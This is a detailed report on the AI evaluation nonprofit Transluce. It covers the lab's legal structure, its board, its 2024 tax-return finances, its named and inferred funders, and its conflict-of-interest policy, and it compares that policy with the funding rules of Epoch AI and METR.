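# Transluce: funding, nonprofit structure and governance

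## The legal entity, its leaders and its board

Transluce is a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco that builds software for examining AI systems and evaluates other organizations' models. Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann of MIT launched it in October 2024 with an open letter, published alongside its first tools. They argued that companies building AI "cannot be the primary arbiters of their safety" because their commercial priorities conflict with that role. They wrote that tools outsiders could trust had to scale, which meant training AI agents to do much of the examining, since a large model has far more internal activity and possible behavior than people can review by hand. The tools also had to be open, so that other researchers could find faults in them and other evaluators could use them. Transluce planned to start with open-weight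 models, which anyone can download, and to take its methods to AI companies and governments only after that public vetting. By late 2026, according to its *Research* page, the lab was investigating incidents involving AI agents on the public internet, evaluating model behavior, and training specialized models to answer questions about other models.

The founders' argument also applies to Transluce. An evaluation has little credibility if someone with a stake in the result controls the evaluator, and who controls a US nonprofit depends on its legal form and board.

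### The registered entity

Transluce is the trade name of Clarity AI Research Inc., the registered name listed on its donation page and in official databases. It is a Delaware corporation formed in 2024, and its federal employer identification number is 99-3262331.

It is also a 501(c)(3) organization. This US tax status exempts charitable, scientific and educational organizations from income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. In exchange, the organization may not distribute its surplus to insiders or take part in election campaigns, and it may lobby only within limits. It can still pay salaries, sell services and end the year with a surplus. Transluce has no owners or shareholders, so its board controls it, and an AI company could not buy a stake in it as it might in a start-up.

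The Internal Revenue Service sorts 501(c)(3) organizations into private foundations and public charities. A private foundation typically gets its money from one family or company, and Congress subjects it to a tax on investment income, a minimum annual payout, and a near-total ban on dealings with insiders. Public charities are exempt from these rules, in most cases because their support comes from a broad enough base. 501c3Lookup, a directory of US charities, classifies Clarity AI Research among organizations that receive a substantial part of their support from government or the general public.

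A charity in that class must usually get at least a third of its support from public sources over five years, and one private donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2 percent of the total. The cap does not apply to gifts from other publicly supported charities, so a charity can pass with a handful of institutional donors. Transluce has not had to pass the test yet, because new charities get their first five years to build a base of support, and it claimed that allowance on its first return. Its status as a public charity is therefore weaker evidence of many donors than it sounds.

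Most of what outsiders can learn about Transluce's internal workings comes from that return, a Form 990, which most US nonprofits file with the IRS every year. The form includes finances, the pay of officers and directors, and answers to a long list of yes-or-no questions about governance. Nearly all of it is public, but donors' names are not. Transluce's first Form 990 covers 29 May to 31 December 2024. The directors reviewed and approved it, and Steinhardt signed it on 14 November 2025. Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' filings, reproduces it field by field. Transluce supplied the answers itself, and the tax code does not require most of the policies that the governance questions cover.

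Transluce reported having no parent, subsidiary, commercial arm or other related organization in 2024.

### Leaders and advisors

Steinhardt is president and chief executive. He is also an associate professor of statistics and of electrical engineering and computer sciences at Berkeley, according to SCAI's *Jacob STEINHARDT* (2025), a biography from a Singapore conference on AI. MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt*, an undated biography from a training program for AI safety researchers, lists him as an assistant professor, probably because it is older. Despite his Berkeley post, Transluce reported on its tax return that he worked 40 hours a week for the organization. He earned his doctorate at Stanford and then, according to LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt*, did postdoctoral research at OpenAI, whose models Transluce now evaluates.

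Schwettmann is chief scientist and also the corporation's secretary and treasurer, which would ordinarily make her responsible for its minutes and accounts. Her background is in brain and cognitive sciences, and MATS's *Sarah Schwettmann* describes her research at MIT on how artificial neural networks represent what they have learned. Transluce says on Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money, that she had founded two nonprofits before this one.

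For the short first year, Schwettmann received $197,271, including a bonus of $18,744, and Steinhardt $168,792, both figures with benefits.

Conrad Stosz is head of governance, meaning AI governance rather than the governance of Transluce itself. He previously worked in federal policy, where he led the US government's center for AI standards. The projects on Transluce's *Governance* page are standards and open letters for the evaluation field. Several come from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs. The 2024 return does not list Stosz among the officers and directors.

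Transluce's advisors lend it scientific standing but are not a check on its management. It names two, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford. An advisor to a nonprofit has no vote unless its bylaws grant one, and nothing on the return suggests that Transluce's do. Both advisors are also close to Steinhardt, the chief executive. Liang supervised his doctorate, and Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that lists Steinhardt on its team page.

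### Four directors and three votes

That check has to come from the board. On the return that Siviq reproduces, Transluce marked four people as directors:

| Director | Other post at Transluce | Hours a week | Payment in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | President and chief executive | 40 | Salary |
| Sarah Schwettmann | Chief scientist, secretary and treasurer | 40 | Salary |
| Francois Alexander Allain | None | 3 | $5,600 |
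| Mike McCormick | None | 1 | None |

Elsewhere on the same return, Transluce reported three voting board members, two of them independent. The mismatch with its list of directors may arise because the IRS instructs nonprofits to list everyone who served as a director at any point in the year, but to count only the voting members in office on the last day. A director who left before 31 December would be listed but not counted. A non-voting director or a clerical error could also explain the difference.

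Under the form's definition, a board member is independent only if the organization did not pay that person as an officer or employee, and did not pay them more than $10,000 for other work during the year, excluding reasonable fees for serving on the board. The member and the member's family must also have had no reportable dealings with the organization, such as a loan or a sizable contract.

Steinhardt and Schwettmann both drew salaries, so neither can be one of the two independent members, which leaves Allain and McCormick. Allain can count as independent despite receiving $5,600, provided it was a director's fee or payment for outside work and not a wage. The third voting member must then have been one of the founders, but the return doesn't show which.

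If the count is right, the outside directors, Allain and McCormick, held a majority at the end of 2024 and could have replaced the chief executive under an ordinary majority rule. If both founders had votes, the board was evenly divided between two founders and two outside directors, who could block a decision but not force one. Transluce reported that no officer or director had a family or business relationship with another, which makes it more likely that Allain and McCormick could act independently in practice.

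This information about the board is two years old, and the membership may have changed since. The return for 2025, due by mid-November 2026 with the usual extension, should show whether both founders have votes on the board.

Transluce's board decides whether to remove a director, and donors, staff and the public have no say. Transluce reported that it has no members or stockholders, that nobody outside the board can elect or appoint a director, and that no board decision needs an outsider's approval. Boards of this kind usually fill their own vacancies, and the bylaws set out how directors may vote out a colleague. A court or a state attorney general can intervene when directors breach their legal duties to a charity, but not for poor judgment alone.

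The arrangement protects Transluce from a takeover, since no donor or AI company has the right to appoint a director. But if the directors strayed from the mission, or became too close to the companies they are supposed to help examine, nobody could vote them out. In Siviq's copy of the return, Transluce promises to give its governing documents to anyone who asks, so a donor could read the rule on removing directors before giving.

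### A funder on the board

One of the two independent directors, Mike McCormick, appears to run an organization that gives Transluce money. A person of that name is chief executive of Halcyon Futures and has worked on grants, investments and new projects in AI security since 2022, according to MATS's *Mike McCormick*. The Delphi Podcast, which interviewed McCormick as Halcyon's founder, described Halcyon as a nonprofit with an investment fund attached. In an older version of its About page, preserved on another website, Transluce thanked Halcyon Futures and the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences for their support.

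The return lists no employer for the McCormick on the board, and the MATS biography does not mention Transluce, so the identification is based on the name, the field and the funding. The two are very probably the same person, and what follows assumes they are.

None of this conflicts with the "independent" label. Under the IRS's instructions, a director does not lose independence by donating, however large the gift. The form's test is whether the organization pays the director. Reporting "two independent members" therefore does not mean that those two people have no financial ties to Transluce.

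As a director, McCormick can vote on anything that comes before the whole board, but he cannot decide anything alone. In 2024, those matters included the budget, which covered everyone's salary, and the yearly review of the conflict-of-interest policy. A board also normally appoints and dismisses the chief executive. Halcyon has no right to fill McCormick's seat, since Transluce reported that no outside party may appoint a director. The law also requires a director acting for a charity to put its interests ahead of an employer's.

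Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* rules out any funding that would give a funder editorial control over the lab's outputs or put an area of research off limits. It also requires personnel, including board members, to report potential conflicts when they carry out or oversee certain evaluations.

The internal conflict policy is narrower. According to Transluce's summary on the return, a director or officer with a conflict may not take part in deliberations or decisions "regarding the transaction". If Halcyon and Transluce were negotiating a grant agreement, McCormick would have to leave the matter to the other two voting board members. The summary does not cover broader questions on which a funder may have views, such as which projects to expand or how fast to hire. Whether a gift with no conditions counts as a "transaction" depends on the policy's full wording, which Transluce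 provides on request.

A decision could also affect a company in which Halcyon's fund has a stake, even when Halcyon is not a party to the deal. Disclosure is the main safeguard in such cases, because the other directors can exclude a colleague from a decision only if they know about the conflict.

There is a reasonable case for having such a director. McCormick took no pay, knows the field, and has a reason to care whether Transluce spends its money well. Halcyon's strongest source of influence is its ability to stop giving, which it would have without the seat. The seat adds an early look at the budget and a vote on it. How much that matters depends on Halcyon's share of the budget, which the public version of the return doesn't show because it omits donors' names and the amounts they gave.

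### Internal controls

The conflict policy relies on recusal and on a conflict statement that every director and officer completes and signs each year. The directors review the policy at least annually, and Transluce reported that it regularly monitors compliance. For 2024 it reported no loans or grants to insiders and no business dealings with them or their families. These disclosures are useful evidence about self-enrichment, but they do not cover gifts that a director's organization makes to Transluce.

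Transluce reported having a whistleblower policy, meaning a written procedure for raising concerns and protection for those who use it. On its older About page, Transluce also encouraged employees, contractors and other stakeholders to report concerns through an outside compliance firm. An outside channel is valuable at a lab this small. Transluce had seven employees in 2024, and without it, a complaint about either founder would have had to go through the other founder or straight to a board on which at least one of them had a vote.

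An independent accountant audited the 2024 accounts, and the audited totals for revenue and expenses match those on the return to the dollar. Transluce had no audit committee, or any other committee with authority to act for the board, so the full board made every formal decision and kept minutes of its meetings. A board of three or four people hardly needs committees, but without them no standing group that excludes the founders oversees the audit or executive pay.

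Transluce also reported on the form that it had no written policy on keeping and destroying documents. Nonprofits often lack one in their first year, and the tax code does not require it. The policy matters somewhat more for an evaluator than for most charities, because an outsider checking a disputed finding a few years later will need the underlying records.

In the return that Siviq reproduces, Transluce answered no when asked whether its process for setting the chief executive's pay included approval by independent persons, data on comparable salaries, and a written record made at the time. It gave the same answer for its other officers. But in the explanatory notes, it wrote that it had benchmarked all salaries against similar organizations and discussed them with independent advisors, and that the board had then approved a budget that included them.

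Both answers can be true. The benchmarking supplies the comparable data, but voting on a whole budget is different from having independent people approve one person's salary and record why, especially if a founder took part in the vote. Under IRS rules, a charity that completes all three steps gains a legal presumption that the pay is reasonable, which the IRS then needs contrary evidence to rebut. By its own answer, Transluce did not have that protection for its founders' pay in 2024.

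## Where the money comes from

In its first tax period, 29 May to 31 December 2024, Transluce received $6,909,526 in revenue: $6,870,000 in contributions, $34,945 in investment income and $4,581 in miscellaneous income. On its Form 990, it reported no government grants and no program service revenue, which is what customers pay a charity for its work.

### Spending and reserves in 2024

Transluce spent $1,695,493 in the period, nearly half of it on pay. These are the costs in Siviq's copy of the return, with the smallest ones combined:

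| Cost | Amount | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, payroll taxes and benefits | $788,939 | 46.5% |
| Information technology | $482,543 | 28.5% |
| Outside services, except legal and accounting | $140,303 | 8.3% |
| Office space | $129,364 | 7.6% |
| Travel | $72,545 | 4.3% |
| Legal fees | $56,729 | 3.3% |
| Everything else | $25,070 | 1.5% |

Transluce charged all but $3,781 of the information technology bill to its research programs, so most of that money probably paid for computing power rather than office systems.

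The period lasted 217 days, so spending averaged about $238,000 a month. The rate was probably higher in December than in June, since a new lab adds staff and computing over time.

At the end of 2024, Transluce had net assets of $5,214,033. It held $5,156,680 in cash and savings, enough to cover almost 22 months of spending at its average 2024 rate. The return shows $1.1 million in liabilities, but nearly all of it is future rent on an office lease, offset by an asset of almost the same size. Transluce listed no unpaid pledges among its assets, so donors had already paid the money it reported.

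None of the $5.2 million in net assets that Transluce held at the end of the year carried donor restrictions, though a donor could have earmarked a gift that Transluce spent during the year. With that reserve, Transluce could have lost any one donor without an immediate crisis.

### What the public support test reveals

Transluce's figures for the public support test narrow down who its unnamed donors could have been.

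Total support was $6,904,945, the sum of contributions and investment income. This total excludes money that a charity earns from its own activities, and it also excluded Transluce's miscellaneous income. The 2 percent cap for any one ordinary donor (a person, company or private foundation) was therefore about $138,099.

Transluce reported that the portions of gifts above the cap totaled $161,901. Subtracting that from contributions leaves $6,708,099 in public support, about 97 percent of the total and far above the required third.

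The excess and the cap add up to exactly $300,000, which suggests that a single donor gave that amount. This is an inference, because the return gives only the combined excess. But two donors over the cap would have given a total of $438,099, an odd sum in a year when all contributions came to a round $6,870,000. In either case, no ordinary donor can have given more than $300,000, since a larger gift would have left a larger excess.

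That leaves $6,570,000 to explain. If it all came from ordinary donors who stayed within the cap, there were at least 48 of them, most giving close to the maximum. This is unlikely for a lab that spent only $76,418 on fundraising, most of it a share of its officers' pay. More likely, one or more public charities, whose gifts are exempt from the cap, gave large sums.

Some of those charities may have sponsored donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity from which a donor recommends grants. The charity is legally the giver, so if one person had recommended a $5 million grant to Transluce from such an account, all $5 million would normally have counted as public support. A public support score of 97 percent could therefore reflect a few dozen donors or only three or four.

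### The funders it has named

*Our Purpose*, Transluce's older About page, named only Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures as funders and gave no amounts or dates.

Halcyon's tax filing lists a $65,000 grant to Clarity AI Research for general support in 2024, according to Grantable's *Halcyon Futures Inc*, a profile built from IRS data. The profile places the recipient in Sacramento, not San Francisco, but the name matches Transluce's registered name. The grant was the second largest of the three Halcyon made that year, which totaled $185,000.

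Halcyon's $65,000 was less than 1 percent of Transluce's contributions in 2024, so it gave Halcyon little financial leverage, even with Mike McCormick on Transluce's board. Grantable lists a Michael McCormick as Halcyon's chief executive, which makes it more likely that he and the Transluce director are the same person. Halcyon may have given more since 2024, but its $3.3 million in total assets at the time could not have funded a lab of Transluce's size for long.

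Schmidt Sciences, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, has also supported Transluce's chief executive, Steinhardt, personally. Penn Engineering's *Schmidt Sciences to Award $12 Million to Advance Research on Beneficial AI* lists him among the early career fellows of AI2050, a Schmidt Sciences program for AI researchers, and mentions that he founded Transluce. His fellowship is separate from any grant to the lab, and the announcement does not give the size of any such grant.

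Based on the public support figures, Schmidt Sciences gave at most $300,000 in 2024 if it gave through a private foundation, and it could have been the $300,000 donor. Any larger gift must have come in a later year or through a public charity.

### The Manifund appeal

Around the end of 2025, Transluce appealed on Manifund for far more money than it had raised in 2024. It sought $11 million "for this year", and hoped to raise $2 million of that through Manifund and the rest elsewhere. The appeal is undated, but its first comments are from about December 2025, and it mentions AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum released that month. "This year" could therefore mean 2025 or 2026, though 2026 makes more sense for a target set in December.

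At its average 2024 rate, Transluce would have spent about $2.9 million over a full year, so the target was nearly four times that. Transluce gave a rough split for the new money, shown here with the amounts it would imply if applied to the whole $11 million:

| Purpose | Share | Implied amount |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling existing research, with more engineers, computing and infrastructure | 60% | $6.6 million |
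| Evaluating new models and risks of acute public concern | 15% | $1.65 million |
| Governance and public accountability | 10% | $1.1 million |
| New research, such as failures among interacting AI systems | 10% | $1.1 million |
| Overhead, such as office, operations and legal costs | 5% | $550,000 |

Most of the money would go into research and tools, and much less into examining particular models. This fits the founders' view that better tools have to come first, but it also makes Transluce more expensive to run than an evaluator that relies on existing software.

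The 5 percent for overhead covers less than the management and general costs on Transluce's 2024 return, which made up 26 percent of its spending and included part of the founders' pay. Rent, legal and accounting fees, office expenses and insurance came to about $202,000 in 2024, equivalent to roughly $340,000 over a full year. Even with some growth, these costs would fit within $550,000.

The computing plan is harder to reconcile with the 2024 accounts. Transluce wanted to use part of the 60 percent to expand its compute budget tenfold. Its information technology costs in 2024 ran at about $810,000 a year, and ten times that is $8.1 million, more than the whole 60 percent allocation. Transluce may have had a smaller compute budget than those costs suggest, expected discounts and donated computing, or planned to expand over several years.

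Two safety researchers endorsed the appeal in its comments. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that he would be excited to see others donate, and praised Transluce for working on important problems early. Ethan Perez of Anthropic called Transluce's work "among the best safety research out there". Both can judge the research better than most donors, so their praise is good evidence of its technical quality. It is weak evidence of Transluce's independence, because both work for companies whose models Transluce might evaluate.

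By mid-June 2026, the appeal had raised $40,250 on Manifund, 2 percent of what Transluce had sought there. Manifund's page for Steinhardt showed five donations, four of $10,000 and one of $250, all from about March. The wider campaign may have raised more elsewhere, since a donor with a million dollars to give would be more likely to deal with Transluce directly. On its current donation page, Transluce gives no target and asks prospective donors to email it.

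### Gifts from Anthropic and OpenAI employees

Transluce has disclosed that employees of Anthropic supplied 32 percent of its 2025 revenue from their personal holdings, and employees of OpenAI another 6 percent. These were all unrestricted donations, which Transluce may spend on any part of its work. The companies themselves made no donations or payments to Transluce that year.

Transluce published only percentages, so the dollar amounts depend on its total revenue, which will appear in its 2025 return. If revenue was the same as in the shorter 2024 period, Anthropic employees gave about $2.2 million and OpenAI employees about $415,000. If revenue was $11 million, they gave about $3.5 million and $660,000, respectively.

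Transluce did not disclose how many Anthropic employees donated, which matters as much as the amount they gave. If thirty employees each supplied about 1 percent of revenue, Transluce could offend any one of them without much financial harm, but a single employee who supplied the whole 32 percent could force it to cut staff by not giving again.

Employees of AI companies often hold much of their wealth in their employer's stock. If that is true of Transluce's donors at Anthropic and OpenAI, their ability to give depends on the value of those companies, however many donors there are. A sharp fall in Anthropic's value could shrink donations that make up about a third of Transluce's income all at once, whatever the donors thought of its work.

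Still, Anthropic cannot attach conditions to its employees' own gifts, as it could to a payment from the company. Some employees may give to Transluce because they want outsiders to examine their employer. These donations leave Transluce free to choose its projects, which a contract with Anthropic might not.

The 2025 return is unlikely to show any of this. The IRS will again withhold donors' names, and employees who gave through donor-advised funds will not be listed as the donors even on the confidential list. Their gifts could then count in full as public support, and Transluce could again report a very high public support figure while drawing more than a third of its revenue from the staff of two AI companies.

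### Earned revenue and the unnamed customers

By the end of 2025, Transluce was earning revenue as well as receiving donations. In the Manifund appeal, it put earned revenue at "about 20%" of its funding, up from zero in 2024. It did not name its customers.

If Transluce's 20 percent figure holds for all of 2025, donors supplied about 80 percent of revenue, and the 38 percent from Anthropic and OpenAI employees was nearly half of all donations. This calculation is rough because Transluce used the word "funding" in its appeal and "revenue" in its policy, and the 20 percent may cover only the last months of the year.

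Transluce received no revenue in 2025 from the largest AI developers as organizations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the appeal, however, Transluce counted both companies among more than 25 organizations that had used Docent, its tool for analyzing what AI agents do, and said Docent had played a part in safety testing of Claude 4 before its release.

Other organizations on the list that could have paid include the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, the start-up Penrose, several nonprofit evaluators, unnamed government evaluators and university labs. Thinking Machines, an AI company, is also on the list and could have paid if Transluce did not class it as a frontier model developer. But using Docent is not evidence of paying for it, as Anthropic's case shows.

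The best-documented possible source of income is the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Transluce wrote in the appeal that it served as a contractor to the office, in a passage about giving technical expertise to policymakers, insurers and enterprises. It did not describe the work or give the contract's value or start date. The contract was probably for advice or tools, because as late as November 2026 Transluce reported that it had done no paid evaluations.

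A sizable contract would help explain the 20 percent. If Transluce's 2025 revenue was close to its 2024 total, its earned revenue was about $1.4 million. That would be a lot to collect in software fees from a user base with so many nonprofits and academics. A few large contracts seem more likely, but the EU AI Office's share of them is unknown.

Transluce told donors on Manifund that their gifts would give it time to turn earned revenue into "a sustainable business", and would later subsidize public service work when that work conflicted with commercial incentives. AI developers are an obvious market for its tools and evaluations, and its policy allows it to sell to them. Such sales would make Transluce less dependent on donors but would give the companies it examines direct influence over its income.

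Transluce's 2025 Form 990 should answer part of the question about customers. The form has separate lines for program service revenue and government grants, and charities must break down their service revenue by type of activity. They do not have to list their customers, so only Transluce or the customers can identify them.

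## The rules meant to keep it independent of AI developers

Transluce may take money from the companies whose models it evaluates. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, limits what those companies can get in return and commits the lab to disclosing the funding. The policy covers "AI developers", meaning makers of publicly available frontier models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It also covers affiliated bodies governed largely by the same people, such as the OpenAI Foundation.

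### Limits on funders

Transluce refuses funding that comes with editorial control or puts research off limits, so an AI company can't pay for the right to edit a report or offer a grant on condition that Transluce not study its models. Funders can still restrict a grant to one topic, such as chatbots and mental health. Such a grant doesn't rule out other research, but enough of them would shape what the lab studies.

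The rule on funders applies only to "funding", which the policy defines as monetary donations or revenue. An agreement that gave a developer some say over publication in exchange for access to its systems would not break the rule, as long as no money was involved. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers how the lab reports flaws it finds in AI models. Normally, Transluce tells the developer about a new security vulnerability and waits no more than about 60 days before going public. The policy makes an exception when Transluce has signed a non-disclosure agreement to get privileged access. The agreement may prevent Transluce from following the usual process, and the lab then promises only to keep to the spirit of the policy.

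AI developers and their employees may donate to Transluce, and developers may also pay it for evaluations or software. Each fiscal year, Transluce must publish the proportion of its revenue that came from these sources. There is no cap, so Transluce could take all its revenue from developers and still comply. The rules require only a single combined percentage, but for 2025 Transluce gave separate figures for employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

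If someone pays for an evaluation, Transluce must disclose the payment and require AI developers to do the same, even when a company uses the results only to satisfy a regulator or its own internal rules. This makes it harder for a company to pass off commissioned work as unpaid scrutiny. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations by 3 November 2026. The policy doesn't require it to publish the price of an evaluation or explicitly ban fees that depend on the result, though such a fee would arguably amount to editorial control.

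Transluce may also accept free resources, such as computing credits, if it discloses them in the research that used them. These credits do not count toward the yearly percentage because "funding" means money, so a developer could cover much of a project's cost without changing that percentage. Credits can also be less secure than donations, because the provider may be able to withdraw them partway through a project. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) classes philanthropic grants as under the evaluator's control, but provider credits as only partly under its control.

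Transluce does not hold equity in AI developers or any other asset tied directly to their value. If it owned Anthropic shares, a damaging report on Anthropic's AI model, Claude, could reduce Transluce's reserves. The rule applies to Transluce itself, not to its donors or staff.

### A conflicted employee, step by step

Suppose Transluce assigns an employee to evaluate a Claude model for a public report, and the employee's spouse holds a large stake in Anthropic.

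The policy's rules on personal conflicts cover evaluations of a particular system that are meant to provide public accountability or trust, so they might not cover a private evaluation for a company's internal use. An employee with a stake must report it, though the policy doesn't specify when or to whom.

Transluce must take an employee off an evaluation if they work for the developer or have a "significant financial interest" in it, including through a spouse, an unmarried partner or a dependent. A large stake surely qualifies as significant. For lesser conflicts, Transluce can choose between recusal and closer scrutiny of the person's work.

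It is less clear whether the employee could supervise the colleagues who take over. Those who carry out an evaluation and those who oversee it must both report conflicts, but the mandatory recusal rule refers only to carrying it out. Transluce could bar the employee from supervising at its discretion, and probably would.

The employee might instead move to an evaluation of an OpenAI model. Mandatory recusal would not apply, because the spouse's stake is in a different developer. But a harsh report on OpenAI could help Anthropic, so the employee would have a potential conflict to report. Transluce would again decide how to handle it. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter. They treat ties to the maker of a competing drug or device as relevant, and do not let panelists vote on recommendations those ties affect. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation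 Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) cites their rule in a critique of conflict policies in AI evaluation.

When Transluce publishes the Claude report, it must disclose information relevant to potential conflicts of interest, including whether it has received funding from Anthropic, Anthropic's immediate competitors, or employees of any of these companies. Given its 2025 revenue, it would have to mention donations from employees of both Anthropic and OpenAI, but not the amounts. It probably wouldn't have to mention the recused employee, who had no part in the work.

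### Gaps in the definitions

The example is easy to judge because the stake is large. A smaller holding would be harder to judge because the policy sets no threshold for a "significant financial interest". Institutions that do health research often set a numerical threshold. RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* requires staff to disclose relevant holdings of more than $5,000 in a listed company, including those of other household members. For unlisted companies, Emmes' *Financial Conflict of Interest (FCOI) in Research Policy* counts any equity at all. These thresholds trigger disclosure, not automatic recusal, but employees know which holdings count. At Transluce someone has to decide case by case, and outsiders cannot tell whether the decisions are consistent.

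The policy defines "direct equity" as a holding tied to one company's value and not held through a diversified fund, but none of its rules use the term. It may be left over from an earlier draft. The definition was most likely meant to exempt index funds, which would make sense, since many people own a little Google and Microsoft stock through a pension. As written, an employee with a large index fund can't be sure whether it is exempt.

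A "developer employee" is someone who worked for a developer at the time of the gift. If a researcher left Anthropic in March, kept a large block of shares and gave to Transluce in April, the gift would not count toward the yearly percentage, even though the donor's financial interest in Anthropic had not changed. A gift from an investor who had never worked there would not count either. The 38 percent that Transluce reported for 2025 may therefore understate how much came from people with a stake in AI developers.

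The rules on personal conflicts cover "personnel", which includes employees, board members, and contractors whom Transluce's employees directly supervise. Including the board is a strength, because directors have power over the people who do the evaluations. But directors must report a conflict under this policy only if they carry out or oversee an evaluation. A director who owned shares in a developer and stayed out of its evaluations would not have to report them under this policy, though the separate annual conflict statement might cover them. The rules do not cover advisors and outside co-authors unless they also fit one of the three categories.

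The mandatory recusal rule also omits past work, since it applies to someone who "works for" a developer. Bak-Coleman points to Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor in the documentation for its GPT-4o model. Hewitt later co-authored a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o. Under the current policy, he might have to report the consulting as a potential conflict if he counted as personnel, but the finished work would not require him to recuse himself. Bak-Coleman does not show that the consulting affected the report's findings. For comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper.

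### AEF-1 and its authors

Transluce wrote the policy to be consistent with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard from December 2025. According to Transluce, Requirement 2.3 is that evaluators publish and implement a conflict-of-interest policy for their independent evaluations. By that description, a policy could comply whether it bans or allows money from developers.

Other parts of AEF-1 are more demanding. Requirement 2.2 bars the company whose system is being tested from having organizational or financial control over the evaluator. Requirement 2.4 calls for evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest relevant to the particular evaluation, and a checklist covers, for example, whether any staff on the project also work for the company or its direct competitors. According to Adan and colleagues' summary of the standard, evaluators also need enough access, computing power and time,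 and the freedom to choose their methods and present their results.

Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and had a large part in all this. Adan and colleagues cite the standard as "Stosz et al.", presumably referring to Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance. Transluce also hosted the launch in San Diego.

But other organizations took part too. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, lists AEF-1 on its *Careers* page among the standards it contributed to. Transluce's launch event page, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from METR, the RAND Corporation, SecureBio, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute and the University of Illinois, though speaking at the launch does not prove they helped write the standard.

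The Forum had twelve members by late November 2026, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the first part of Bak-Coleman's (2026) critique. He argues that people move freely among evaluators, AI companies and the charities that fund the field. One of his examples is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was once a founding advisor at Transluce.

Evaluators apply the AEF-1 checklist to their own work, and no outside body appears to check whether they comply. The early adopters that the Forum cites are Transluce, METR and SecureBio, all of which had speakers at the launch.

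Honest answers to the checklist can still leave out important information. Bak-Coleman notes that METR's checklist for its Frontier Risk Report, an evaluation of OpenAI and other companies, did not show that one contributor had recently left OpenAI. The relevant question covers only simultaneous employment, so an auditor would have had no grounds to object.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies, says that conditions like those it sets out should be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced". The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and help fund them. Until something like that exists, readers have to trust most of what an evaluator reports about its own conflicts of interest.

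The letter is stricter than Transluce's own policy on commercial ties with AI companies. Its minimum standards are that organizations with staff embedded in frontier AI companies should have no "other significant commercial business" with those companies and should never accept payment that depends on their findings. Jacob Steinhardt, Sarah Schwettmann and Stosz signed it in a personal capacity. Transluce updated its policy about six weeks later, and the current version contains neither limit. Transluce's rules would therefore allow it to sell software to a company while its evaluators were working in that company's offices. The letter has no rule on donations from AI companies' employees.

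### How Epoch AI and METR handle the same money

Two other nonprofits in the field have made different choices. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress and tests AI models, describes its income and investments in *Funders*. METR describes its funding on its About page.

| | Transluce | Epoch AI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from AI developers | Allowed, but none in 2025 | Accepted for some projects | None accepted |
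| Donations from developers' employees | Allowed | No rule in *Funders* | Banned for frontier AI companies |
| What it publishes about donors | Percentages from developers and their employees | Names and amounts, from $70,000 | Names of many donors, without amounts |
| Shares in AI companies | None in AI developers | Some, in a diversified portfolio | Not addressed on its About page |

Epoch AI's list shows how much it depends on a single donor. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization, gave $47.8 million, or about 96 percent, of the roughly $50.1 million in donations since June 2022 that are listed with amounts. Readers cannot do this calculation for Transluce. Epoch AI also names the people behind some gifts from donor-advised funds, such as $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn in January 2025, so donors' identities can be public even when the money comes through an intermediary.

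Epoch AI does not group its donors by employer, and a $50,000 gift from an OpenAI engineer would not appear on its donor list. Transluce's percentages do cover such gifts. Transluce could name its large donors and continue to report the share from developers' staff.

Epoch AI lists AI companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as clients, but does not publish what they paid. Like Transluce, it tries to protect its work through editorial control. When choosing partners, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish.

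METR has the strictest funding rules. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of" frontier AI company employees. The words "at the direction of" would cover an employee who recommended a grant from a donor-advised fund. Transluce's definition of a developer employee does not mention such grants. METR's *Why donate?* explains that it keeps its evaluations trustworthy by relying on a wide range of independent donors. Transluce would have had to refuse 38 percent of its 2025 revenue under METR's rule.

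The ban makes expensive work harder to fund. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that METR has to compete with frontier AI companies for staff. METR still accepts some industry support, including significant free use of the companies' models for its evaluations, research and engineering.

### Whether employees' donations create dependence

Donations can influence an evaluator even if no donor asks for anything. Transluce's managers know roughly where last year's money came from and have to raise more for next year. If they expect a harsh report on Claude to upset donors at Anthropic, they may soften the report or put staff time into another project, perhaps without fully admitting why.

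Adan and colleagues cite Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who rely on industry resources face this sort of pressure even without explicit censorship. Her argument concerns infrastructure such as computing power, but donations could create similar pressure because they also need renewing.

Bak-Coleman doubts that passing AI wealth through a charity before it reaches an evaluator removes its influence, and asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell. He is mainly criticizing billionaires and their foundations, but the objection applies at least as well to employees who give directly, with no foundation in between. He also quotes METR's conflict policy, under which the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. Many people probably would if they learned that staff of the company under evaluation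 had supplied a third of the evaluator's revenue.

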